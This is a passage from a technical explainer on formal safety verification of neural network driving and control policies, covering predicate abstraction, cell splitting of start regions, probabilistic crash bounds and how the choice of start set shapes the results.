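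Most of the work is in step 3. Let A be the group with g ≥ 10 and v ≥ 4, and B the group with g < 10 and v < 4. To find out whether the car can get from A to B by braking, the solver looks for whole numbers g and v that meet four conditions:

- g ≥ 10 and v ≥ 4, so the car starts in A;
- v′ = v − 1 and g′ = g − v′, so it brakes and then moves;
- g′ < 10 and v′ < 4, so it lands in B;
- the network's score for braking in state (g, v) is higher than its scores for holding the speed and for speeding up.

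The first three conditions leave only v = 4 with g = 10, 11 or 12. The program records a transition from A to B if the network brakes in at least one of these three states, and records none if the network holds its speed in all three.

The fourth condition makes the query slow to solve. Each hidden neuron outputs either zero or its weighted input, whichever is larger, so the solver must handle two cases per neuron. Two layers of 64 neurons allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases. A good solver rules out most of them early, but Vinzent and Hoffmann still avoid the full query where they can. They first check whether the transition is possible without the network condition. If it is, they add the network but allow g and v to be fractions, because Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks, solves such queries quickly. If this easier query has no solution, the transition does not exist. If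 Marabou returns a fraction such as g = 11.5, the program runs the query again with g ≤ 11 and with g ≥ 12, and continues in this way until it finds a solution in whole numbers or rules one out.

Adding predicates can greatly increase the number of possible groups. Thirty yes-or-no conditions allow 2³⁰, or more than a billion, combinations of answers. Most of these are contradictory because some answers imply others. For example, a car with at least 20 free cells also has at least 10. If 30 thresholds are spread evenly over the four Racetrack variables, they create only 9 × 9 × 8 × 8 = 5,184 groups. The program works out in advance which answers follow from others, so it never considers the contradictory combinations.

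Coarse groups can also lead to spurious counterexamples. In the example, group B contains the state with one free cell and a speed of 3, from which a crash is unavoidable, so the search finds an abstract path from A through B to a crash. But a car that arrives in B from A has at least seven free cells left, which is more than enough to avoid a crash at a speed of 3. More predicates would separate these cases but also create more groups.

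### The Racetrack experiment

Vinzent and Hoffmann wanted to know how the computation needed for this search grows. They used the four networks, the 35 by 12 map and the 1,000 random solvable start states described at the beginning, plus one start state supplied with the Racetrack model, in which the car is at rest. Each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

The predicates are handpicked, and each compares a position or velocity component with a number. The first predicate for a variable cuts its range in half, and later ones cut the resulting pieces in half.

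The first test used only the given start state and added predicates step by step. A deterministic model with one start state needs no proof, since one can simply run the policy, but the test shows how the groups affect the amount of computation. With few predicates, each group covered a large region in which the network could behave in many different ways, so each query took a long time. Adding predicates made the queries faster but at first increased the number of groups the search reached. This number eventually fell, because smaller groups fit more closely around the few states the car actually visits.

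The second test kept the predicates fixed and added the random start states 100 at a time. The first 100 made a clear difference. After that, the number of reachable groups and the computing time rose only slightly, although the start set became ten times as large.

Their paper reports this result without explaining it, but two effects probably contribute. The first is that new start states increasingly fall into groups that already contain one. Suppose there are 50 groups and a random start state is equally likely to fall into any of them. The expected number of groups that contain at least one of 100 start states is

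50 × (1 − (49/50)¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43.

After 200 start states, the program has examined about 49 groups, and the remaining 800 can add only one more. Since the program examines each group once, those 800 start states add almost no computation.

This can't be the whole explanation if there are many groups. With 5,184 equally likely groups, 100 start states would occupy about 99 and 1,000 would occupy about 910, so the number of occupied groups would still grow almost in proportion to the number of start states. Paths also merge, because a policy trained to reach the goal tends to bring cars from different places onto similar lines through the track. Once a new path enters a group that the search has already examined, it causes no further work, so a new start state adds only the groups on its path before that point.

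Adding 900 start states made little difference, so extending the sample to all solvable states may not make much difference either. But the experiment did not test this, and all its data come from one small map with deterministic actions. Vinzent and Hoffmann call their findings preliminary.

Solvable start states also make the timing test more demanding. From any of the 84 unavoidable states on the strip, the car crashes within seven moves even with the hardest braking. If a crash ends the run, the paths from these states are short and take little work to search. A start set full of them would make the method look faster than it is on the long drives that matter in practice.

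In a 2022 follow-up paper with Marcel Steinmetz, Vinzent and Hoffmann again used 1,000 random start states on Racetrack, and this time they reported results. The method proved nothing safe until they had added every possible predicate, and by then each group contained a single state, so no abstraction remained. Listing the reachable states one by one took less than a second for each network, so the method offers no practical advantage on Racetrack. On their other tasks, which involved stacking blocks, sliding tiles and loading a truck, this enumeration ran out of memory.

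The same paper shows that a policy can make verification faster, even though the network must also be analysed. With many predicates on Racetrack, the search under a fixed policy took less time than a search that allowed every action, because a car that follows one policy reaches far fewer groups. The time saved also depends on the start condition. Examining all groups in advance would make it possible to answer questions about any start set but would lose this saving, so in practice a new start condition requires a new run.

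### When unsafe states affect the cost

In the 2021 experiment, Vinzent and Hoffmann described the reachable unsafe states as "of secondary interest". They only wanted to measure how much computation the search needed, so the program continued after reaching an unsafe state until it had found every group reachable from the start states. If the unsafety condition had used thicker walls but the car had moved as before, the program would have examined the same groups in about the same time.

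Continuing the search past an unsafe state can also be worthwhile when one does want a result. As Vinzent and Hoffmann explain in the 2022 paper, reaching an unsafe state shows at most that some start states are bad, and the rest may still be provably safe. On the sliding-tile puzzle, they proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe, which they could not have done by stopping at the first unsafe state.

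Most tools do stop, however, because a single genuine crash is enough to refute safety. The computing time then depends on how soon the search happens to reach an unsafe state, and a bad policy can take much less time than a good one. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, checked three networks on the same sliding-tile puzzle with a program that stops at the first crash:

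| Neurons per hidden layer | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Unsafe, after two moves | 4 min 41 s |
| 32 | Safe | 11 h 4 min |
| 64 | Safe | 11 h 45 min |

Part of the difference comes from network size, but the program also had much less to do for the first network because it needed only one path of two moves. Comparing computing times across a mix of safe and unsafe policies can therefore be misleading. A tool may appear to handle large start sets well because it quickly finds a crash in each.

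Unavoidable start states make this problem worse. If we draw ten start states at random from the 315 on the strip, the chance that at least one is unavoidable is more than 95%. A program that stops at the first crash may then return "unsafe" within seconds even for the best possible policy, so we can't use its running time to estimate how long a real proof would take.

This may have happened in the 2022 Racetrack test. For comparison, Vinzent and Hoffmann tried bounded model checking, in which a solver searches for a path of a given length from a start state to an unsafe one. It found crashes after three steps for all three networks, taking between 37 seconds and just over five minutes. The paper describes the start states only as randomly chosen and does not say that they were solvable. A crash after three steps could be the network's mistake, or the car could have started too fast and too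 close to a wall for any policy to save it.

Bounded model checking also finds short crashes easily but has difficulty proving that there are none. If the policy is safe, no crash ends the search early, so the method has to check longer and longer paths. Each step adds another copy of the network to the query. In 12 hours on Racetrack, it reached paths of only 12 steps with the smallest network and seven with the largest.

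A backward search starts from the unsafe set instead of the start set, so the work depends on how many states lead to the unsafe set. The program uses the start set only to check the result or to stop early when it reaches a start state. A safety margin around every obstacle gives the program more states to begin with, while extra start states add little work. If few states lead the policy near a wall, a backward search can finish quickly even for a very large start set. The difficulty is working out which earlier states could lead to a given state when the policy is a large network.

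### Choosing predicates automatically

Until 2023, someone had to choose the predicates by hand. On several tasks, computing time was lowest with a medium number of predicates and rose steeply with fewer or more. Vinzent and colleagues automated this choice with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which splits groups whenever it finds a spurious counterexample.

The program begins with no predicates, so all states are in one group. That group contains both start states and unsafe states, which gives a suspicious path of length zero. If no start state is unsafe, the path is spurious, and the algorithm adds the unsafety condition φᵤ as its first predicate. The later method for probabilities starts with φᵤ as its first predicate. In both methods, the definition of a collision therefore affects how states are grouped from the start.

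A complicated definition therefore makes the search take more computation. The program accepts only linear conditions, such as "g < v − 1", and splits a longer formula into its individual comparisons, each of which becomes a predicate. A rectangular obstacle needs four comparisons. A condition on the distance between two discs involves squares, so it would first have to be replaced by straight edges, and a closer fit requires more edges.

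Later predicates also come from the unsafe set, by a calculation that runs backward along the suspicious path. Suppose the car on the strip starts with a speed of 4 and between 10 and 12 free cells, and a crash means g < 0. With the two predicates used above, the search finds the spurious path on which the car brakes twice and crashes. To test it, the program works out when this could really happen:

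- the car has crashed if g < 0;
- it crashes after braking once more if g < v − 1;
- it crashes after braking twice more if g < 2v − 3.

At a speed of 4, the last condition requires fewer than five free cells, which no start state satisfies. The path is therefore spurious, so the program adds all three conditions as predicates, and the new groups rule the path out. The second and third conditions also describe the states removed in the first two rounds of the backward calculation of avoidable states. In effect, the predicates now capture part of the braking distance, but only as much as this path required.

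Some paths are possible in the abstraction but not under the policy. Suppose a suspicious path starts with 10 free cells and a speed of 4 and holds that speed until the car crashes on the third move. The network would actually brake after the first move, when 6 free cells remain. The abstraction allows the path because it groups this state with one that has 9 free cells, where the network holds its speed. The program can then add the predicate "g < 9", which separates the two states, and it carries this condition back to the earlier steps as before.

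Vinzent and colleagues call this witness splitting. Their alternative separates the state the car reached from every other state, which takes more predicates in each round. The alternative was faster on some easier problems, but witness splitting solved three more problems overall. Both methods are complete, meaning that with enough time and memory they always end in a proof or a genuine counterexample.

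Neither method checks which variables the network's decision depends on. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues use a solver to find variables that can change within certain limits without changing the network's choice, and split the groups only along the other variables. On the strip, if the network would brake at any speed from 3 to 5, a new predicate should concern the free cells rather than the speed. Their approach sometimes reduced computing time, but no version of it was consistently better.

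Each round of refinement ends as soon as the search finds an abstract path to an unsafe state, so finding such a path sooner shortens the round. For each group, the program counts the predicates whose values differ from those φᵤ requires, and it examines the groups with the lowest count first. On one block-stacking problem with an unsafe policy, this ordering reduced the time from about eight hours to less than three minutes. It also helped with proofs, because a proof usually comes after many rounds in which the program finds and removes spurious paths.

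With these improvements, Vinzent and colleagues proved 14 of 27 combinations of network and task safe and 6 unsafe, leaving 7 undecided. They compared their program with nuXmv, a widely used general-purpose model checker. On three of the six unsafe cases, at least one of nuXmv's methods found the crash faster, but nuXmv proved no policy safe. This is strong evidence that proving policies safe requires specialised methods. The results provide little evidence about cars, because the researchers had dropped Racetrack as too easy and included no other driving task.

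### Ruling out impossible actions

In 2024, Vinzent and Hoffmann extended the method to policies that choose only from the actions possible in the current state. This filter keeps a policy from counting as safe just because it has stalled, but it makes the solver's queries harder to solve.

Without a filter, the network chooses braking if braking has the highest score. If a filter removes impossible actions, then for each other action, such as speeding up, either braking must score higher or that action must be impossible. With nine actions there are eight such conditions, and each can hold in two ways, so there may be 2⁸ = 256 combinations to consider on top of the cases inside the network.

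Many of these exceptions can't occur in a given group. If a group on the strip contains only moving cars, all of them can brake, so the program can drop that exception from the query. Such simplifications, together with a better way of writing the conditions for the solver, cut the time on the smallest block-stacking problem from 8,550 seconds to 17. The same network without a filter took 5 seconds.

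The filter still added noticeable overhead on larger problems. The program solved four fewer block-stacking problems with it than without it. On the sliding-tile puzzle it solved three more, and in all three the policy was unsafe. These extra solutions are probably another effect of stopping at the first unsafe state. Once the filter prevents a policy from stalling, the policy may reach an unsafe state, and the program can then stop without completing a long proof.

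The 2024 program also stops following a path once it reaches the goal, so an unsafe state beyond the goal no longer counts. This reach-avoid version added no significant computing time and changed none of the results. For future work, Vinzent and Hoffmann suggest continuing after the first counterexample to find out which start states are safe. This would be especially valuable for driving, since one bad start state would no longer prevent the program from checking the others.

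### Bounds on the crash probability

When actions have random outcomes, one crash path is usually not enough to refute safety, because the program has to add up the probabilities of the crash paths from each start state. If the limit is 10% and each path has a probability of 0.01%, the program has to find more than 1,000 paths. The amount of computation therefore depends directly on how many paths lead into the unsafe set and how probable they are.

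Vinzent and colleagues extended policy predicate abstraction to this problem in their 2026 paper. The program first finds the abstract start state with the highest worst-case crash probability. If this probability is within the limit, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the program collects abstract crash paths, beginning with the most probable, until their total exceeds the limit. It then checks whether these paths really exist, whether the network follows them and whether they share a start state. If any of these checks fails, it splits the groups and starts another round.

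The program can also work without a fixed limit. It then tightens the upper and lower bounds on the crash probability from the worst start state until they are at most five percentage points apart. Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 32 combinations of network and task, again with 12 hours and 4 gigabytes for each. The analysis finished in 16 cases. In five others, the final bounds were less than 30 percentage points apart, and in the remaining 11 the upper bound was still 100%.

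In ten of the 16 completed cases, the probability of reaching an unsafe state was at least 95%, so the program had to establish only that the policy almost always fails from its worst start state. The lowest probability in a completed case was between 17% and 19%. None of the experiments came close to the very small probabilities that matter on the road, where the program might have to account for a huge number of unlikely paths. Even in these tests, the program gathered more than 10,000 paths at a time in eight cases, and six of those runs did not finish.

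The limit also affects how long the search takes. For one network that stacked four blocks, the true probability lay between 27% and 28%. The program took 399 seconds to prove that it was at most 50%, but 805 seconds to prove that it was at most 30%, because a limit closer to the true value leaves less room for over-approximation. With a filter for impossible actions, the program took about 15 minutes to show that the same network exceeded a limit of 10%, but had not decided limits of 20% and 30% after 12 hours. Someone who needs only a rough guarantee can save a lot of time by choosing a generous limit.

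General-purpose tools did much worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated the problems for five established probabilistic model checkers. Four solved none, and the fifth solved only one, in 180 seconds. The new program solved that case in less than 80 seconds.

None of the 32 cases involves steering or braking a car. The closest is a logistics problem in which a truck delivers packages and may drop one if it carries more than one at a time. All four of its cases remained unfinished, with the probability of a dropped package somewhere between 10% and 100%.

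## Continuous vehicle models and the splitting of the start region

In Racetrack, positions and speeds are whole numbers, so a program can in principle list every start state. A real car's position and speed vary continuously, so even a start region one centimetre wide contains infinitely many states, and the program has to follow the region as a whole. The analysis becomes less precise as the region gets wider, so many studies cut the start region into small cells and check each one separately.

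### How the computed region grows

At each step, the program bounds the network's outputs over the current region and applies the vehicle model to get the next region. Both operations can add states the car never enters, and the program treats them as reachable in the next step. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) warn in *POLAR-Express* that these errors can build up heavily when the start region is large and the program stores only a range for each variable.

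Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the policy moves it sideways by u = −x/2. Its new position is x/2, so a car that starts within 1 m of the centre is within a millimetre of it after ten steps. A program that stores only ranges records that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, but not that a car on the left always moves right. Adding the two ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5, so the computed region grows by half at each step, although the true region shrinks by half. After ten steps, the computed region extends almost 58 m to each side.

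Range arithmetic causes the same problem inside the network. Suppose a network has two neurons and outputs max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x). For x between −1 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the computed output range is −1 to 2. The true outputs lie between 0 and 1. The bound is much tighter when the input range is narrow. For x between 0.9 and 1, the computed range is 0.9 to 1.1, and the true output is 1.

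The shape of the region matters too. If the motion turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it has sides 1.41 times as long. If a new upright square is computed after each turn, then after eight turns the original square is back where it started, but the computed one has sides 16 times as long. Specialists call this growth the wrapping effect.

A Taylor model avoids much of this growth because it describes the current state as a formula in terms of the start state. In the lane example, the program would keep the formula x/2, and the region would shrink as it should. Wang and colleagues find that tools that track such formulas often handle large start regions and long horizons better than tools that compute only ranges, but take more computation.

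A tool that tracks formulas verified a drone with 12 state variables in about nine minutes, while none of the six other tools its developers tried produced a valid proof. The developers ran this comparison themselves, although they say they tuned the other tools' settings for each task.

### Splitting the region into cells

Smaller cells delay the growth but don't stop it. Suppose in the lane example any position more than 2 m from the centre is unsafe, and the program uses only ranges. Without splitting, the program can prove the car safe for one step. The table shows how many steps it can prove safe after splitting the start range, and how many cells the same splitting produces with more variables.

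| Intervals per variable | Steps proven safe in the lane example | Cells with four variables | Cells with six variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 13 | 100 million | 1 trillion |

Each tenfold refinement adds only six steps, but with four variables it multiplies the number of cells by 10,000. The cells are independent, though, so many processors can work on them at once.

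Programs save computation by splitting only the variables that matter most, or only the cells that fail. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives many examples from a friendly competition between verification tools. In one task, a robot has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. The tool CROWN-Reach split the start region into 640 cells and took 129 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network. It needed only 25 cells and 21 seconds for a second network, which had been trained on whole sets of inputs to make it less sensitive to small changes.

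The choice of tool can matter even more. With the same network and start region, one tool used 1,400 cells to verify a pendulum and another used 12. The number of cells is therefore a poor measure of how difficult a start region is in itself.

Some teams shrink the start region when they can't verify all of it. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the CORA team reduced each of the four start ranges to 40% of its width. The entry appears as verified, with an asterisk, but the proof covers only 2.6% of the original volume. For a drone, the JuliaReach team proved safety with the ranges of six variables cut to one-hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. They listed the full task as undecided, which is the clearer way to report such a result.

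### A small racing car

The racing car in *Case Study* drives at up to about 2.4 m/s through a hallway with right-angle turns. Its start region is a strip 20 cm wide in the middle of the hallway, and a state is unsafe if the car is within 0.3 m of a wall. The check covers seven seconds, which *Case Study* explains is enough time for the car to reach top speed, take the first turn and drive about halfway down the next hallway. The paper doesn't explain the width of the strip or check whether its states are avoidable.

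The networks have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons each and receive 21, 41 or 61 of the 1,081 laser distance measurements in a full scan. The researchers first cut the strip into 40 cells, each 0.5 cm wide, and tried widths of 0.2 and 0.1 cm if the verification failed.

With 21 measurements, the tool verified 7 of 12 networks. It took 1 to 2.5 hours per cell on average, so verifying a network took two to five days of processor time. With 41 measurements, it verified 98 of 100 cells for a smaller network and didn't finish the other two within 24 hours. With 61 measurements, it verified none of the networks.

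The network accounted for only about a tenth of this time. The sensor was much harder to analyse. Near a corner, a laser beam may hit either of two walls, depending on where the car is in the cell, and the program has to follow both possibilities. Each additional beam can add more such cases.

The researchers then drove a real car with each of the 12 networks that use 21 measurements. Each network made ten runs in the ordinary hallway and ten with most of the reflective surfaces covered. Grouping the runs by verification result gives the following totals:

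| Verification result | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified with 0.5 cm cells | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Verified with 0.2 cm cells | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not finished with 0.1 cm cells | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Tool crashed | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In *Case Study*, the verified networks completed 91% of their runs safely and the others 90%. These totals don't support its conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces are covered.

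In the ordinary hallway, cell width was more informative. Networks that could be verified with wide cells usually drove safely, while the two that needed narrow cells crashed on 18 of 20 runs despite their proofs. The researchers suggest that needing narrow cells is a sign that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input. This is plausible, but the training method could also explain the difference, because all the networks in the first row were trained with one algorithm and those in the next two rows with another.

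The missing avoidability check matters little for the seven verified networks, because each proof also shows that the unsafe states can be avoided from the start states for at least seven seconds. A separate check is needed only when a proof fails.

### Adaptive cruise control

One task in the 2025 competition involves two cars on a straight road. The car in front suddenly slows down, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of the car behind. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define the start region by these ranges:

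| | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Front car | 90 to 110 m | 32 to 32.2 m/s |
| Rear car | 10 to 11 m | 30 to 30.2 m/s |

Both cars start with zero acceleration, and the front car then receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the gap must never fall below

D_safe = 10 + 1.4·v,

where v is the speed of the rear car in m/s. At 30 m/s, this is 52 m, so the unsafe set contains many states in which the cars are far from touching.

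All five tools in the competition verified the network. Four took between 0.6 and 27 seconds. The fifth took less than 0.1 seconds, but it assumed the network updates its output continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues tried seven tools on another version of the task, with a smaller network. Three couldn't decide it, and the successful ones took between 3 seconds and 33 minutes.

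The competition report describes the scenario but doesn't justify the ranges or check that their states are avoidable. A short calculation shows that they are, at least for five seconds, and also that the task is very easy. In the worst case, the gap starts at 79 m, the front car drives at 32 m/s and the rear car at 30.2 m/s. If the front car brakes at full strength immediately and the rear car simply holds its speed, the gap after five seconds is

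79 + 1.8·5 − ½·2·5² = 63 m,

or slightly less with air drag. The required distance is 52.3 m. A controller that never reacts to the car in front would therefore pass the test, although it would violate the safe distance within the next two seconds. The task is useful for comparing tools, but a proof says little about whether the network brakes when it should. A longer horizon or a smaller starting gap would make it more demanding.

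### Aircraft collision avoidance

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) bases its start region on the task. It studies a version of ACAS Xu, a system that directs an unmanned aircraft once a second to fly straight, turn left or turn right. The start set contains every encounter in which another aircraft is just entering sensor range, assumed to be a circle with a radius of 8,000 feet. A state is unsafe if the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart.

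The paper calls the sensor range a reasonable assumption. For simplicity, it also assumes that the two aircraft fly at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and that the intruder flies straight. The controller has five networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and uses the previous advice to select the next network.

This start region has to be split because the possible positions form a ring, and any single box around the ring also contains its centre, where the aircraft would collide. The researchers divided the ring into 629 arcs and the possible headings on each arc into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 cells. If the program couldn't prove a cell safe, it split the cell into eight by halving it in each of three variables, and repeated this at most once.

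The program also has to follow different sequences of advice. If all five options were possible every second, there could be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences in 20 seconds. After each step, the program merges similar regions with the same advice until no more than five regions remain. This keeps the computation manageable, but the merged regions include some states the aircraft can't enter.

After 12 days on a 24-core machine, the program had proved 90.3% of the start set safe. It had not shown that the other 9.7% was unsafe, and the researchers left the search for real collisions to future work. The proven share was about 75% when the other aircraft approached from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere. Those two front directions also took about 50 times as long to analyze. Reporting the results by start state shows engineers where to look for weaknesses or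 switch to a more cautious controller.

Clavière and colleagues did not check whether all their start states were avoidable, and in their model some are not. Suppose the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying straight towards the first. The first advice takes effect after one second, and the sharpest turn is 3 degrees per second. After 6.13 seconds, the aircraft can have moved at most 479 feet sideways, and at most 74 feet separate the two lengthwise. They are therefore no more than

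√(479² + 74²) ≈ 485 feet

apart, whatever the controller advises, so no controller could have achieved 100%. With the other aircraft directly ahead, this applies only to headings within about a quarter of a degree of a direct course, so such states probably explain little of the missing 9.7%.

### Why cells near the edge need the finest splitting

Near the edge of the avoidable region, even a good policy only just stays out of the unsafe set. A proof of this requires a computed region that does not extend across the remaining gap. In the lane example, the region around a cell becomes 17 times as wide in seven steps. If the centre of the cell is then 10 cm from an obstacle, the cell can be at most 1.2 cm wide at the start, and if it is only 1 cm away, the limit is 1.2 mm.

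Some cells lie across the edge between avoidable and unavoidable states. No amount of computation can prove such a cell safe as a whole. Splitting it produces some pieces that can be proved safe, but others still lie across the edge.

Suppose a car can brake at 6 m/s², travels at up to 30 m/s and has up to 100 m of free road. From speed v, it needs v²/12 metres to stop. If we divide speed and distance into ten intervals each, the boundary between states where the car can stop in time and states where it can't runs through 17 of the 100 cells. Those cells contain both kinds of state, so they can't be proven entirely safe or entirely unsafe. With 100 intervals each, the boundary runs through 170 of 10,000 cells. The share that can't be proven falls from 17% to 1.7%, but the number of these cells grows tenfold. With four variables, the same refinement would multiply the number of boundary cells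 by about 1,000. It therefore makes sense to split only the cells near the boundary.

The boundary that matters directly for verification separates states that are safe under the policy from states that are unsafe under it. For a good policy, this boundary lies close to the edge of the avoidable region. A bad policy also crashes from states well inside that region, so difficult cells appear there too. Cells in which the network switches between two actions can also be hard to verify, even far from any obstacle, so the difficult directions in the aircraft study don't necessarily lie near the edge of the avoidable region.

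### Different controllers for different start states

Finer splitting can't help if the policy really crashes from a cell. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train another controller for such cells. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a controller to stay provably safe for one step, then for two, and so on up to the required number. During training, give extra weight to cells that the verifier can't prove safe or that come close to the unsafe set.
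2. Verify the finished controller on the whole start region and store it together with the cells it can handle.
3. Group the remaining cells by the type of violation, such as which obstacle the car might hit, and train a copy of the controller for each group.
4. Verify the copies and repeat step 3 until every cell has a controller.

At the start of a run, the system looks up the cell that contains the current state and uses the stored controller for it.

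In a lane-keeping task, the car starts within 0.5 m of the lane centre, at an angle of up to 0.2 radians and a speed of up to 0.5 m/s. It must stay within 0.7 m of the centre and obey limits on its angle and speed. One controller was enough to prove the whole start region safe for 80 steps. Controllers trained with five existing safe reinforcement learning methods could be proven safe over the whole region for at most eight steps, although more than 99.9% of their simulated runs were safe. The best of them was proven safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the start region, so only a few difficult cells prevented a proof for the whole region.

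The proof came with lower performance, as the verified controller earned an average reward of 214, compared with 383 for the best of the other methods. The reward measures how close the car stays to the lane centre and its target speed.

In a second driving task, where the car had to avoid five moving obstacles, two controllers together covered the whole start region for 50 steps. Using several controllers helped most for a drone flying in three dimensions, where a single controller was provably safe for 15 steps from 74.7% of the start region and several together covered all of it.

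Wu and colleagues specify their start regions without justifying them and don't check separately for avoidability. Their successful proofs show that every start state is avoidable for the verified number of steps. If the region had contained an unavoidable state, step 4 would never have ended, and the developers would not have known whether to train longer or to change the start region. A backward calculation beforehand would help prevent this.

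They don't report the size of the controllers or the total verification time, so the amount of computation is hard to compare with that of the other studies. The vehicle model is a small neural network that approximates the equations of motion, and the proofs apply only to this approximation.

### Undecidability

Reachability for continuous models is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm always stops with the correct answer for every vehicle model, start set and unsafe set. Wang and colleagues note that this is true even of systems that move in discrete steps, if their equations are nonlinear. This is because sufficiently complex equations can simulate a computer. A program that could always predict whether such a system reaches a certain state could also predict whether any computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

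A particular car may still be verifiable. The tools above proved many systems safe, and Racetrack is decidable because it has finitely many states. But there can be no general guarantee that splitting the start region further will eventually produce an answer.

One way around the problem is to accept a slightly weaker answer. *Case Study* mentions dReach, a tool based on this idea. It reports either that the system is safe or that it would be unsafe after a change no larger than a chosen number δ. This is a reasonable compromise for cars, since a policy that becomes unsafe when a wall moves by a millimetre is not safe enough to use.

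### The distance to end-to-end driving models

In an end-to-end driving model, a single neural network turns camera images into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Current models can have billions of adjustable weights. The largest racing-car networks that the tool verified had about 19,000 weights each, so a model with one billion weights is more than 50,000 times as large. These networks also received only 21 distances as input, while a driving model usually processes images from several cameras, and one full-HD colour image contains about 6.2 million numbers.

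The four studies used simple, fully connected networks, in which every neuron connects to all neurons in the next layer. *Case Study* avoided convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, because the tools would have had to convert them into much larger fully connected ones. Many driving models now also contain transformers, and research on verifying them is at an early stage.

Faster analysis of the network would not be enough to close this gap. In the racing-car study, analysing the network took only about 10% of the total time, and the rest went into modelling the car and its laser sensor. This modelling would be even harder for a camera-based car on a public road, because there is no formula for the camera images as there is for the laser distances.

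## What a result says about the policy

The effect of the start set on a verification result is easiest to see when we know how the policy behaves from every state. We rarely know this for a neural network, but we can work it out for a simple hand-written rule.

### A braking rule on the one-lane strip

On the one-lane strip, a car with g free cells ahead and speed v changes its speed by at most one and then moves. Let the following rule stand in for a learned policy: slow down by one if g is less than 2v, and otherwise hold the speed. The rule never speeds up. From the 315 states of the strip, it does as follows:

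| Speed v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe under the rule | 35 | 35 | 34 | 32 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 151 |
| Crash, but avoidable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 25 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 80 |
| Unavoidable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 84 |

The rule brakes too late at high speed. A car that holds its speed uses v cells and then needs v(v − 1)/2 more to stop, so it should hold its speed only if it has at least v(v + 1)/2 free cells. At speed 3 this is 6 cells, which equals the rule's threshold of 2v. At speed 4 the car needs 10 free cells, but the rule lets it hold its speed with 8.

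At speed 4, the car stops safely if it starts with 6 or 7 free cells and crashes if it starts with 8. With 7, it brakes at once and stops with 1 cell to spare. With 8, it holds its speed on the first move, leaving 4 cells, then brakes to speed 3, leaving 1, and hits the wall on the third move.

More room always makes the task easier for the best possible policy, but a particular policy may use the extra room badly. It is therefore unreliable to test only the tightest situations and assume the rest are easier. At speed 4, the safe and unsafe states alternate in pairs: the car is safe with 10 or 11 free cells, crashes with 12 or 13, and so on. A tester who tried every fourth value from 6 to 34 would see eight safe runs, although the rule crashes from 14 of the 29 states at this speed where a crash is avoidable.

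### The same rule against three start sets

Suppose three teams verify this rule with the same model and the same definition of a crash, but with different start sets:

| Start set | Start states | Result | Start states that lead to a crash | Of these, avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable states with speed at most 3 | 136 | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| All avoidable states | 231 | Unsafe | 80 | 80 |
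| All states | 315 | Unsafe | 164 | 80 |

All three results are correct. The "safe" result is useful if something guarantees that the car enters the strip at speed 3 or less. With all avoidable states as the start set, any genuine counterexample shows that the policy made a mistake. With all 315 states as the start set, a single counterexample doesn't show this, because every policy would crash from 84 of the 164 crashing start states.

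Many tools stop at the first counterexample they find, which may well be uninformative about the policy. On the full strip, a search for the shortest crash always returns an unavoidable one, because from 28 states the car crashes on its first move whatever it does. From start states where a crash is avoidable, the car never crashes before its third move.

### Sorting the counterexamples

A developer can sort each counterexample by checking whether the path exists in the model under this policy and, if it does, whether another policy could have avoided the crash from the same start state.

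- If the path doesn't exist, the counterexample is spurious and calls for a more precise analysis.
- If it exists but no policy could have avoided the crash, the crash is unavoidable. The developer should then ask how the car could get into that start state.
- If it exists and another policy could have avoided the crash, it is a policy fault, and the developer should change or retrain the policy.

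The second question comes from research on testing learned policies. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, object that earlier testing methods looked for any sequence of events that led to a failure, even if the policy was not to blame. They call a state a bug only if some other policy does better from it. Let V^π(s) be the value that policy π achieves from state s, and V*(s) the best value that any policy can achieve. Then s is a bug if

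|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0.

For collisions, the value is 1 if the car never crashes and 0 if it does, so a state is a bug exactly when the policy crashes from it and another policy would not. If the value is instead 1 for reaching the goal, a bug is a state from which the policy fails to reach the goal but another policy could.

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to safety in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, using driving as an example. A state is a bug if the policy accelerates towards a wall, but not if an object runs into the car and the car could not have prevented it. When the policy accelerates towards a wall, all the earlier states on that run are also bugs, including one 27 steps before in which the car turned a corner well.

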